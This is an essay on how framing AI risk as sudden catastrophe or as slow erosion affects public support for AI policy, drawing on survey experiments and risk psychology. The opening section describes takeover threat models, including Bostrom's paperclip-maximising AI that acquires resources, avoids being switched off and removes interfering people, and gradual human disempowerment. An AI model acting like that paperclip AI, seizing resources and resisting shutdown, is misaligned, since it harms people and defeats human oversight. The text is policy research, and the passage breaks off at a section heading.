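# Slow Erosion or Sudden Catastrophe: How the Framing of AI Risk Affects Public Support for Policy

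## Two pictures of how AI could go wrong, and how support for policy is measured

Framing means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out, which can change how people judge it. There are two broad framings of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. In the sudden catastrophe framing, AI quickly causes a disaster, such as a takeover or an attack that kills many people. In the slow erosion framing, harm builds up in small steps, none of which looks like a disaster, as people lose jobs, skills and relationships to machines and eventually lose control of their own institutions.

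Either story can end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, but the two may affect the public differently. A government that wants to restrain a profitable technology needs voters who stay concerned about the danger, and campaigners and researchers disagree about which story produces such voters.

### A takeover and a slow decline

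The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) defines both stories in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or cripple it beyond recovery. Her main illustration is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which someone gives a superintelligent AI the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system will make more if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it acquires computers, then factories and energy, and gets rid of the people who might interfere. Each gain makes the next one easier. This is an extreme case of alignment risk, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers and users did not intend.

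According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and together weaken the systems that society relies on "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh likens this to the frog in slowly heating water and imagines how it might look in 2040. In her scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate close to impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, causing a blackout from which a sturdier society might have recovered. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer trust the news riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate.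 Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's version, the slow path still ends in sudden catastrophe. The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts (one superintelligence or many lesser AI systems), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular sectors) and how it grows (by direct acceleration or by the buildup of interacting damage). She thinks decisive risks call for central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks call for a network of oversight bodies in different sectors that share what they observe. People who fear one of these dangers might not support the remedy for the other.

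*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI could go wrong without a sudden catastrophe. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after anyone.

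In the United States, payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People earn money by working and spend it on things they want. Once AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that do not. Wages largely disappear, and households lose their say over what the economy produces. Early signs could be misleading, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

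Culture has had a different safeguard: ideas needed people to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems weaken this safeguard because they can produce and spread ideas themselves. People also have understandable reasons to accept AI friends, tutors and therapists, which offer patience that other humans often cannot.

In discussing the state, Kulveit and colleagues look at taxes, security forces and law. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of a state that lives on taxes from AI profits. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, but that check on the state disappears if machines replace them. And if AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may be unable to understand it without a machine's help.

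Using one system to repair another can backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but also makes citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Competition between firms and between states can produce either outcome without anyone planning it.

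Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both slow scenarios assume technology determines what happens, include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as passive. On this view, job loss and surveillance would provoke strikes, political movements and open conflict, so the future would branch or reverse instead of steadily getting worse as it does in the scenarios.

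### Six differences under one label

A typical message about a sudden AI takeover differs from one about gradual job loss in more than speed. The messages also differ in how far off the harm is, how severe it is, how easily people can picture it, who suffers and whether anyone is to blame. Any of these differences could affect how an audience responds.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds a similar set of differences between sudden and gradual loss of control. The sudden kind involves a single AI that acts competently along a direct chain of cause and effect. The gradual kind involves many systems interacting through feedback loops, with a result nobody intends. Chin's historical parallels illustrate why blame is harder to assign in the gradual kind. Chin compares the sudden kind to the 1973 coup in Chile, where the army overthrew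 an elected president, and the gradual kind to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. It took an official investigation to establish that one large sell order had set off a wave of selling by automated traders, on which the market had come to depend over a period of years.

Here are four messages that a campaign about AI might use, compared on the six differences. The entries are rough judgments.

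| | Job loss | A child harmed by a chatbot | Gradual loss of control | Extinction by takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | Slow erosion | Slow erosion | Slow erosion | Sudden catastrophe |
| Speed | Slow, one layoff after another | Quick for one family, slow across society | Very slow | Fast |
| Distance in time | Now or soon | Now | Years or decades | Disputed |
| Severity | Serious, often recoverable | Grave, for a few | Permanent, for everyone | Total |
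| Vividness | Familiar | Very high | Low | High, though nobody has seen it |
| Victims | Workers, perhaps the reader | Children | Everyone and nobody in particular | Everyone |
| Blame | Employers, AI companies | One company | Hard to place | The AI system and its maker |

Three of the four messages count as slow erosion, but they have little in common. Job loss and harm to children are harms that people already see or expect soon. Gradual loss of control gives the audience no particular person to picture, no date and nobody to blame. Slow erosion therefore includes both the most familiar message in the table and the most abstract. In some respects the chatbot case is closer to the takeover than to gradual loss of control, because both give the audience a scene to imagine and somebody to hold responsible.

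Most AI experiments compare present harms with extinction, as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's headline experiments do. The message test by the organisation Seismic also compares harms that differ in much more than speed. If the nearer harm has a stronger effect in these experiments, speed may not be the reason, and the result would not show that warnings about gradual loss of control will persuade anyone.

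### Two kinds of framing

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) distinguishes two things that researchers call "framing". An equivalence frame puts the same fact in different words. For example, "two-thirds of voters favour the policy" can become "one-third of voters oppose it", and "a hundred families a day lose their homes" can become "36,500 families a year lose their homes". An emphasis frame highlights a different fact about the same issue. For example, one speaker on homelessness describes its effects on children, and another describes its cost to the emergency services.

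About nine in ten frames tested in political framing experiments are emphasis frames, according to a review that Brugman cites. Most frames in AI research are too. A text about biased hiring software and a text about extinction describe different events, so a reader who responds differently to them may simply think that one event is worse. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is closer to a test of equivalence frames. Participants read briefing packets whose wording made AI systems sound more or less like people, then answered questions on topics such as who is responsible for AI harms and whether humans might lose control.

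Speed can hardly be an equivalence frame, because how fast a harm arrives is a fact about the harm. Researchers could still isolate it much better than they usually do. For example, they could write two texts in which AI eliminates ten million jobs in the same industries, starting in the same year, but within six months in one text and over fifteen years in the other. Everything else in the table would stay fixed, at least as written.

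Experiments with emphasis frames are more like real political argument, because politicians and journalists do not limit themselves to rewording a single fact. Some well-studied emphasis frames also correspond to rows of the table. An episodic frame presents a single case and a thematic frame presents the broad context, which is roughly the contrast between the harmed child and gradual loss of control. A responsibility frame identifies who caused a problem or who should solve it. A campaigner who only wants to know which of two leaflets works better can compare them whole, but showing that one works because it describes something slow or something sudden requires the stricter design.

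### How a survey experiment works

Most of the evidence on AI messages comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a survey (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*). One group might read about job loss and another about an AI takeover, while a control group reads nothing. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI. Any difference in their later answers comes from the texts and random noise.

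The estimate is a subtraction: average answer in the group that read the text, minus average answer in the control group. Suppose 1,000 people read a text and 58% of them support mandatory safety tests, against 52% of 1,000 people who read nothing. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of the noise, is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. That is good evidence of some effect and poor evidence about its size. With 200 people per group the standard error would be 5 points and the same result could easily be luck. Differences between two persuasive messages are often smaller than the difference between a message and silence, and an experiment can miss them just because it is too small.

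One survey shows why random assignment matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about extinction by AI. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People with little prior familiarity changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The event probably did change minds. But the audience had chosen to come, 93% of them already thought the risk should be a global priority, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether a talk about job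 loss would have had a larger effect, or how either talk would affect people who would never attend.

Even with random assignment, researchers cannot control what people infer from a text. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that respondents who learn one thing about a scenario update their beliefs about others. For example, respondents who are told that an imaginary country is a democracy also change their minds about where it is. Similarly, a reader who learns that AI will take jobs "suddenly" may also assume that more jobs will go, or that someone did it deliberately. Even the ten-million-jobs experiment would need to state the scale, date and cause in both versions, and then check what readers had understood.

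EGAP also warns that if respondents have met a message many times before the survey, the control group has in effect already received it, and the measured effect shrinks. This could make job loss look less persuasive in an experiment than it is in politics, where years of repetition may have already persuaded people. An unfamiliar argument such as gradual disempowerment has more room to change people's views, provided they can follow it in the minute or two they give to a survey.

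### From worry to lasting support

"Does it work?" is an incomplete question about a message, because studies measure different kinds of success. It helps to arrange them as a ladder:

- perceived risk: how likely or how serious people think a harm is
- support for a policy: whether they favour a particular measure when an interviewer asks about it
- salience: how high the issue ranks among the problems they think most important
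- action: whether they vote on it, give money, write to a representative or protest
- durable support: support that survives time, counterarguments and visible costs, or a policy that survives changes of government

Worrying about AI does not necessarily lead people to support a particular policy. They also have to believe that the policy would reduce the danger they worry about, and they may reach a different conclusion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own side to have it. Another is that "risky" partly means "important" to them. The finding is a correlation and does not show that raising fear would raise support for AI weapons, but it is a reason not to treat fear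 of AI as a proxy for wanting restrictions.

Salience, or how important people consider an issue compared with others, differs from support because respondents can approve of a measure without having to choose between AI and the price of food. American polls show high support for regulation. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Yet in a poll covered by Gizmodo, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, even after rising more than any other issue in a year.

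Asking "how urgent is AI regulation?" puts AI in the respondent's mind. An open question is a tougher test. In AP-NORC's *2026*, a survey about the public's priorities for that year, people named up to five issues for the government in their own words. About seven in ten mentioned the economy, 44% immigration and 41% health care. A message about AI has to compete with those issues for attention, and it can raise approval of a policy by ten points without drawing any attention away from them.

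It is even harder to learn from a questionnaire how people will act. EGAP cites work by Taylor Boas and colleagues, who gave Brazilian voters information about corruption in both a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same setting. The effects on support for sitting politicians were very different. An AI study measures more than intention if it gives people a real petition to sign instead of asking whether they would sign one.

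Measuring whether an effect lasts requires at least one follow-up survey. Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* addresses the common criticism that survey experiments find real but fleeting effects. What matters for politics is whether an effect lasts for weeks or months. Laws take longer than that to pass, and opponents use the time to point out the drawbacks. Opinion that looks weak in a poll can also strengthen once the danger becomes real. In a discussion of AI polling at The Argument, an online magazine, one speaker recalled that before the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States, there was little sign in surveys of how badly Republicans would suffer for it in 2022.

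## The view that sudden disaster alarms people more than slow loss

On one view, warnings about AI have to describe a sudden catastrophe, because slow losses do not frighten people enough to make them act. This view depends on the psychological claims that people fear a sudden disaster more than an equal loss spread over years, and that they adapt to gradual change so fast that they barely notice it. If both claims are right, a story about an AI takeover should worry the public more than a story about gradual loss of control, even when both end equally badly.

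The evidence comes almost entirely from outside AI. Psychologists have done a lot of research on how people feel about power stations, epidemics, rail accidents, shrinking fish stocks and the climate, but little of it isolates the effect of how quickly harm happens.

### Dread and the unknown

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues tried to explain why some technologies feel riskier than others that kill more people. They asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, skiing and vaccination. Participants rated each one on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes immediately or later, whether a careful person can avoid it, and whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once.

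The answers formed two clusters. Fischhoff and colleagues used "dread risk" for hazards that can kill many people at once, are likely to be fatal and produce a gut reaction. They used "unknown risk" for new hazards that people do not choose, that have delayed effects, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed to them understand well. Slovic later also counted lack of control and an unequal split of risks and benefits as part of dread.

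Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 American adults recruited online in 2013. These participants put the 30 risks in nearly the same order as the 1978 group (a rank correlation of 0.83). The same two dimensions appeared, and dread had more influence than in 1978.

An AI takeover would presumably score high on both dread and unknown risk. It is new and poorly understood, it could kill everyone, and nobody could avoid it by being careful. Gradual loss of control is harder to place. Few people will feel dread when a firm hands its purchasing decisions to software, but the harm is unfamiliar, delayed and difficult to observe, which are marks of an unknown risk. The theory therefore predicts more dread of a takeover, but not that people will be calm about slow erosion.

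Dread also combines several things other than speed. In the 2013 data, hazards rated as more catastrophic, meaning that they kill many people at once, also tended to seem more fatal (a correlation of 0.68) and less controllable (−0.63). Catastrophe ratings had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with how soon a hazard kills. People who dread nuclear power might be reacting to the size of an accident, their inability to prevent it or the likelihood of death, and these correlations cannot separate the three.

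The potential to kill many people at once is also not enough to make something seem very dangerous. Commercial aviation had the highest catastrophe score of all 30 items, 6.0 out of 7, while smoking scored only 2.4. But participants gave smoking an average risk rating of 56 and aviation only 34. The least risky item was rated 10, and handguns had the highest rating, 77. Participants were thinking about the risk of death, and smoking kills far more people than aviation.

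A higher risk rating did not clearly lead people to want more safety measures. In 1978, participants wanted the largest safety improvements for the activities they considered riskiest. In 2013, that correlation was small enough to be due to chance, and participants on average found the current risk from handguns acceptable. The 2013 result deserves little weight, though, because the same participants on average wanted skiing to become at least seven times safer, which is hard to take at face value.

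Another common explanation for the fear of sudden disasters is the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A plane crash is a single event that people see pictures of and remember, while deaths from diabetes happen one at a time and seldom make the news. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that availability might explain why their participants rated some activities as more catastrophic than people did in 1978. For example, the rating for handguns rose by almost two points, and a gunman in Florida had killed several people shortly before the survey. But this explanation is a guess made after the fact, because nobody measured which events participants had in mind.

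Textbooks may overstate how certain it is that media coverage makes people misjudge how common dramatic deaths are. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) describes work on this belief by its psychologist Thorsten Pachur. The belief goes back to a single 1978 study, in which Lichtenstein and her team asked people to estimate the yearly deaths from about 40 causes.

Availability favours whatever harms people have seen or heard about, whether sudden or slow. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, although many people have watched one in a film. Someone whose friend has lost translation work to a machine has a much better example of slow erosion than a film gives of a takeover.

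### Why terrorism frightens people more than climate change

Terrorism is a typical dread risk because it kills many people at once and the victims can do little to protect themselves. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) recount in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that fatal road crashes increased. Climate change threatens far more people, but it does not produce the same urge to avoid the danger.

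Elke Weber, who co-wrote the 2013 replication, had already asked in 2006 why global warming does not scare people yet. According to the summary in *Tipping points ahead?* (Formanski, Pein and colleagues, 2022), people tend to picture climate change as slow and steady, which makes it seem more predictable and controllable than it is. On this account, the mistaken picture keeps people calm, and a warning about abrupt change should correct it and alarm them.

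The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a different explanation, which Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, discuss. Sunstein imagines three environmental problems. One of them has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last is certain to kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in every case:

0.000001 × 200,000,000 = 0.5 × 400 = 1 × 200 = 200.

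Sunstein thinks the government should give priority to the problem that could kill 200 million people, because losing most of a country is more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He worries that it would come last in practice, since people "often neglect low-probability, high-harm risks", and he thinks this neglect partly explains why many people care little about global warming.

Weber's account implies that campaigners should warn people that AI could go wrong suddenly. But if Sunstein is right, people who consider an AI takeover very improbable may ignore it, however terrible it would be. The view that sudden catastrophe is more alarming would then hold only for people who find the catastrophe believable.

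### The same number of deaths, at once or over several years

A test of whether speed itself matters would have to keep the number of deaths the same and change only how they are spread over time. Neither of two papers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin does this, though both seem to at first.

*The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) varied the number of deaths and kept the time fixed. In the first experiment, 83 Spanish students imagined an unknown, deadly disease that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated how afraid they would be from 0 to 10. Fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. Similar patterns appeared for poisonous fumes from a factory and for an earthquake, though some of these experiments were very small. The fumes experiment had 30 participants,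 or about ten for each death toll, and its 1.6-point rise from 10 to 100 deaths had a standard error of 1.1, so that result alone could easily be due to chance.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think fear levels off because a typical social circle has roughly 100 people. For much of human history, someone who lost their whole group might have been alone for days or longer, with nobody to help them find food or watch for predators. A disaster that kills 1,000 people instead of 100 adds little to that loss. When the researchers asked other participants how many deaths would make them as afraid as possible, the median answer was 100, and the median size of the participants' social circles was 77. But the correlation between the size of a participant's circle and the number of deaths they gave was weak, at 0.11.

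The plateau does not seem to come from confusion about large numbers, because people were clearly more upset at the thought of losing 1,000 euros than 100. The plateau also depended on who was in danger. German students feared a disease in Germany more if it would kill 100 people rather than 10, but for a disease in Egypt the number made no significant difference.

Fear was already near its maximum for a disaster that killed 100 people in the reader's own town. If fear stays at about that level for death tolls far above 1,000, which these experiments did not test, warnings of human extinction may frighten people no more than warnings of a local attack.

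Bodemer and colleagues used computer simulations to compare equal death tolls at different speeds, but they did not ask people how they felt. They argue that it is rational to fear 100 deaths at once more than 10 deaths a year for ten years, because people who die sooner also lose the years they would have lived and the children they would have had.

They illustrate this with a population of 40, consisting of ten children, ten young adults, ten older adults and ten elderly people. At each step everyone moves up one age group, the elderly die and every young adult has one child. A sudden disaster kills five young adults at step 1, while a slow risk kills one young adult at each of steps 1 to 5. The population then develops as follows:

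| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden disaster | 40 | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Slow risk | 40 | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |

Both populations end up at 30, but the one hit by the sudden disaster gets there sooner. The gaps between them (4 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1) add up to 20, which Bodemer and colleagues count as 20 lost "people-years". Their larger simulations, one of which used the age structure of the United States in 2010, mostly gave the same result. The difference was largest when the victims were children or young adults. In a small population whose older members died, the difference shrank over time and sometimes reversed.

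The argument's weakness is that the sudden disaster always strikes at the start of the period over which the slow risk kills people, so the disaster's victims die earlier on average. If the five young adults in the example died together at step 5 instead, the population would stay at 40 until then, and it would lose 20 more people-years to the slow risk than to the sudden disaster. The simulations show that early deaths harm a population more than late ones, but this does not give people a reason to fear sudden deaths as such.

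In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time* (2020), Guyse, Keller and Huynh asked 101 American students to rate three ways in which 24 people could die over three years: all in the first year, eight each year, or all in the last year. Other versions involved 600 deaths or began 15 years in the future. Depending on the version, between 55% and 62% of the students rated the even spread highest.

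This may not show that people find concentrated deaths worse, because Guyse and colleagues also asked about saving 24 or 600 lives, and 57% to 60% of students preferred an even spread there too. Dread cannot explain that preference, and the students may simply have liked even distributions. They were also rating how good a distribution was, not how much it scared them, and the question didn't indicate that the deaths in a given year would happen in a single disaster.

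Other studies have found that people mind deaths less when they are concentrated in one accident. Rheinberger and Treich review research on "catastrophe aversion", which means preferring many small accidents to a few large ones when the expected number of deaths is the same. Of the 19 results they list, three show catastrophe aversion, thirteen show the opposite, and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. When they had to divide a safety budget, 23% wanted to spend it on preventing large accidents.

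This tally probably exaggerates how little people mind catastrophes. For example, one of the thirteen results comes from a question about 100 islanders at risk from a disease. Participants could give everyone a small dose of serum, leaving each with a 10% chance of dying, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners, who would then face a 5% risk while the southerners faced 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose to treat everyone alike because it was fairer. That option counts as more catastrophic only because the variance in the number of deaths is 9 instead of 8.75, a difference nobody would notice.

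Blame may also matter. In another study that Rheinberger and Treich describe, participants said that the authorities should answer for a series of small accidents, but that a rare large accident was a random event. Contrary to the usual assumption that slow harm has no culprit, steady losses can look like negligence because somebody had time to stop them.

Catastrophe aversion seems to depend heavily on the kind of hazard. A study of nuclear accidents found it, while a study of road accidents did not. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that this is because drivers feel they have some control over their risk and people who live near a reactor do not. An AI takeover is more like a nuclear accident in this respect. But the result concerns lack of control as much as suddenness, and people would have little control over the gradual scenario either.

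People may fear a single large disaster more than a hazard that kills steadily, yet still want the government to work on the steady hazard. Participants in most of these studies imagined themselves as planners deciding what was best for others, and they may have set their own fear aside. If so, dread would increase perceived risk more than it increases support for policy. But there is only weak direct evidence that people fear a sudden loss more than an equal slow one. Psychologists have shown more convincingly that people dread some kinds of hazard, and that those hazards tend to be deadly and uncontrollable as well as sudden.

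### How people get used to decline

The other claim is that gradual change escapes notice. Ecologists call one version of this shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation treats the environment it knows as normal, so it underestimates how much has already disappeared. The idea originated in fisheries research, where young fishers treat today's catches as normal because they have never seen those of 50 years ago.

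Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared older with younger people, or experienced with inexperienced ones. Of the 77 measures of how people perceived the environment, 64 pointed clearly in one direction or the other. In 55 of those 64, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they expected more of nature or saw more decline. The pattern was strongest for natural resources such as fish (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate change (24 of 31). Some differences were large. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers considered over 80% fewer seabed species depleted than the oldest did.

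Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, ignoring its size and statistical significance. About 80% of the measures also came from people such as farmers and fishers, who depend on nature for a living. City dwellers might notice even less, or they might have learned about the decline from the news.

In studies of shifting baselines, older people did notice the change. Younger people had a lower baseline because they had not seen the earlier conditions. These studies are therefore good evidence that societies forget, but weaker evidence that individuals miss slow changes in their own lives. An AI campaign aimed at today's adults would mainly need to account for the second problem.

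In a 2019 paper, *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Frances Moore and colleagues addressed this faster kind of adaptation, in which unusual temperatures soon stop seeming unusual. If people reset their idea of normal weather every few years, they compare each summer with other recent hot summers, and the climate can keep warming without any one year standing out.

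People often call this the boiling frog effect, after the story that Kasirzadeh also uses. The story is a memorable metaphor for the claim that people overlook gradual change, but it is not biologically true and provides no evidence for the claim.

### Making a gradual change look sudden

Some of the best evidence that abruptness affects what people notice comes from an experiment on gradual warming. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu and colleagues showed one group a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town and showed another group whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. They matched the two data sets so that the warming trend was equally strong in both.

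The idea came partly from Princeton, New Jersey, where the local lake had not frozen for several years. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account of the project, describes how long-term residents mourned the loss of ice skating. The town had not had dramatic floods or wildfires, but people could remember whether they had skated.

Participants who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more than those who saw the temperature data did. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures. Across 799 participants, the groups' average ratings of impact differed by 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.54), so the average person in the lake group saw more impact than about 66% of the temperature group. The result also held for data from real lakes.

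Liu and colleagues think this happens because yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden change. The line on a temperature graph rises unevenly, so it is hard to say when anything changed. But a lake that used to freeze in most winters and now rarely does seems to have passed from one state to another. To test this, the researchers showed about 400 people one of the two kinds of graph and asked whether they saw a shift, and in which year. People who saw the yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a shift, and they agreed more about when it had occurred.

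This fits the illusion account well but does not rule out others. A frozen lake is easier to understand than a column of temperatures, and losing it means losing something people enjoy. The team acknowledges that mental effort and emotional connection could contribute. The experiments also measured only perception, not whether people who saw the lake data became more willing to pay for, or vote for, climate policy.

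The finding supports the claim that people notice abrupt changes more easily, but it weakens the conclusion that AI campaigners must therefore talk about sudden catastrophe. The lake example described a gradual loss, and the right presentation made it more striking without adding a disaster. Something similar may be possible for AI if there are clear thresholds that people can recognise.

### Telling people that the change will be sudden

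Formanski and colleagues ran a more direct test by telling people that the climate would change either steadily or abruptly. Climate scientists use the term "tipping point" for a threshold at which a small additional push can change the state of a whole system, such as the Greenland ice sheet. Advocates of tipping-point warnings hope to correct the comforting belief that warming will be slow and controllable, while critics fear they will make people feel helpless.

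The experiment ran online in the summer of 2020 with 381 participants, nearly all German. One group read that unchanged emissions would cause a constant rise in temperature, then watched a straight line appear on a graph. Another read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, and watched a curve that bent upwards. A third group read only general facts about climate change, and a fourth read nothing. Both forecasts contained the same warning that the changes might exceed what civilisation and nature could adapt to.

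The two forecasts described the same problem with the same possible outcome and differed mainly in the path to it. Comparing them is therefore a much better test of the effect of speed than comparing lost jobs with human extinction.

Participants understood the message. On a 7-point scale, those who read about tipping points rated abrupt climate shifts as more likely than those who read about steady warming (5.57 against 4.81, or d = 0.54). They did not become more worried:

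| Average on a 7-point scale | Tipping points | Steady warming | No message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of abrupt shifts | 5.57 | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| Overall perceived risk | 5.67 | 5.64 | 5.62 |
| Kills or affects many people at once | 2.84 | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Control over the consequences | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| Negative feelings | 6.36 | 6.28 | 6.24 |

Perceived risk differed by 0.03 points between the two forecasts, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.3. Formanski and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 81 times as likely if the messages had no effect on perceived risk as if they had one. A small effect remains possible, but this is reasonably strong evidence against a large one. People who read about tipping points also felt no less able to do something about the problem, contrary to the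 critics' prediction.

Formanski and colleagues also offered participants a chance to win a €50 voucher and asked how much of it they would donate to an environmental organisation. People who had seen a forecast offered about €7 more than people who had seen no message, regardless of which forecast they had seen. This exploratory result only just reached statistical significance, so it may not replicate, but it suggests that a specific forecast might encourage donations whether or not it includes a sudden change.

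Perceived risk may not have changed for several reasons. Participants were mostly young women who already saw climate change as a serious threat, and their negative feelings averaged 6.3 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. The text was abstract and didn't include dates or a concrete example such as a melting ice sheet. The study also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had recently heard a lot about exponential curves.

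More vivid treatments have sometimes worked. Formanski and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people became more concerned and more willing to act after watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about abrupt climate collapse. Follow-up studies had inconsistent results. A simulated climate negotiation also made tipping points feel less remote to participants. But a disaster film combines sudden change with characters, destruction and two hours of viewers' attention, so its success would not show that suddenness caused the increase in concern.

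The averages also count against the sudden-catastrophe view. Participants placed climate change at 2.75 on the scale from chronic to catastrophic, closer to where the Americans in 2013 had put smoking (2.4) than nuclear power (6.0). This comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed. Still, participants were very worried about climate change even though they saw it as a gradual harm, so people evidently can become alarmed about such harms, at least after decades of public argument.

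### From climate and accidents to AI

Some of this research applies to AI better than the rest. Psychologists developed the idea of dread for technologies in general, and a takeover scenario shares the features that make people fear nuclear power. People convinced that a takeover was likely would probably dread it. The evidence is a weaker guide to how many people can be convinced, because everyone already knows that planes crash and reactors melt down, but an AI takeover has no precedent.

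The studies of equal death tolls are harder to apply to AI. Twenty-five deaths are the same loss whether they happen in one accident or in separate ones, but a takeover and the disappearance of millions of jobs can't be equated this way because there is no common unit for lost lives, lost work and lost political influence. Most slow harms from AI are not deaths, so the problem would remain even if researchers agreed about how people respond to concentrated deaths.

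Shifting baselines could be less of a problem for AI than for fisheries, because AI is changing faster. Most adults will remember how people worked and studied before chatbots, whereas few remember the fish stocks of the 1950s. But gradual disempowerment might not look like a decline while it is happening. Changes in a lake's freezing go in the direction people have reason to worry about, but in the wage model described earlier, pay rises before it collapses, so people who watched closely would see things getting better.

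The Formanski experiment is the most useful starting point for AI because it varied how a threat would unfold while keeping the possible outcome the same. By analogy, telling people that AI will cause a given harm abruptly may change what they expect without making them more concerned. But opinions about AI are probably less settled than young Germans' opinions about the climate, and a message can more easily sway people who have not made up their minds. An AI version of the experiment, perhaps built on the ten-million-jobs comparison described earlier, would need to include undecided people.

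## The view that near and familiar harms move people more than extinction

Some people who worry about human extinction think they should talk to the public about nearer, more familiar harms instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns should start with harms people already see or expect soon, above all job loss and harm to children. They hope this would make AI a higher priority for voters and give politicians a reason to regulate it. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

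By late 2025, scientists and company leaders had been warning about extinction for almost three years, and no mass movement had followed. About 60% of people told pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI, but that share was not growing. Web searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare. There were hardly any for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. The team admits that search data are volatile, and a burst of searches after a news story is weak evidence of lasting interest.

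### Why warnings of extinction might fail

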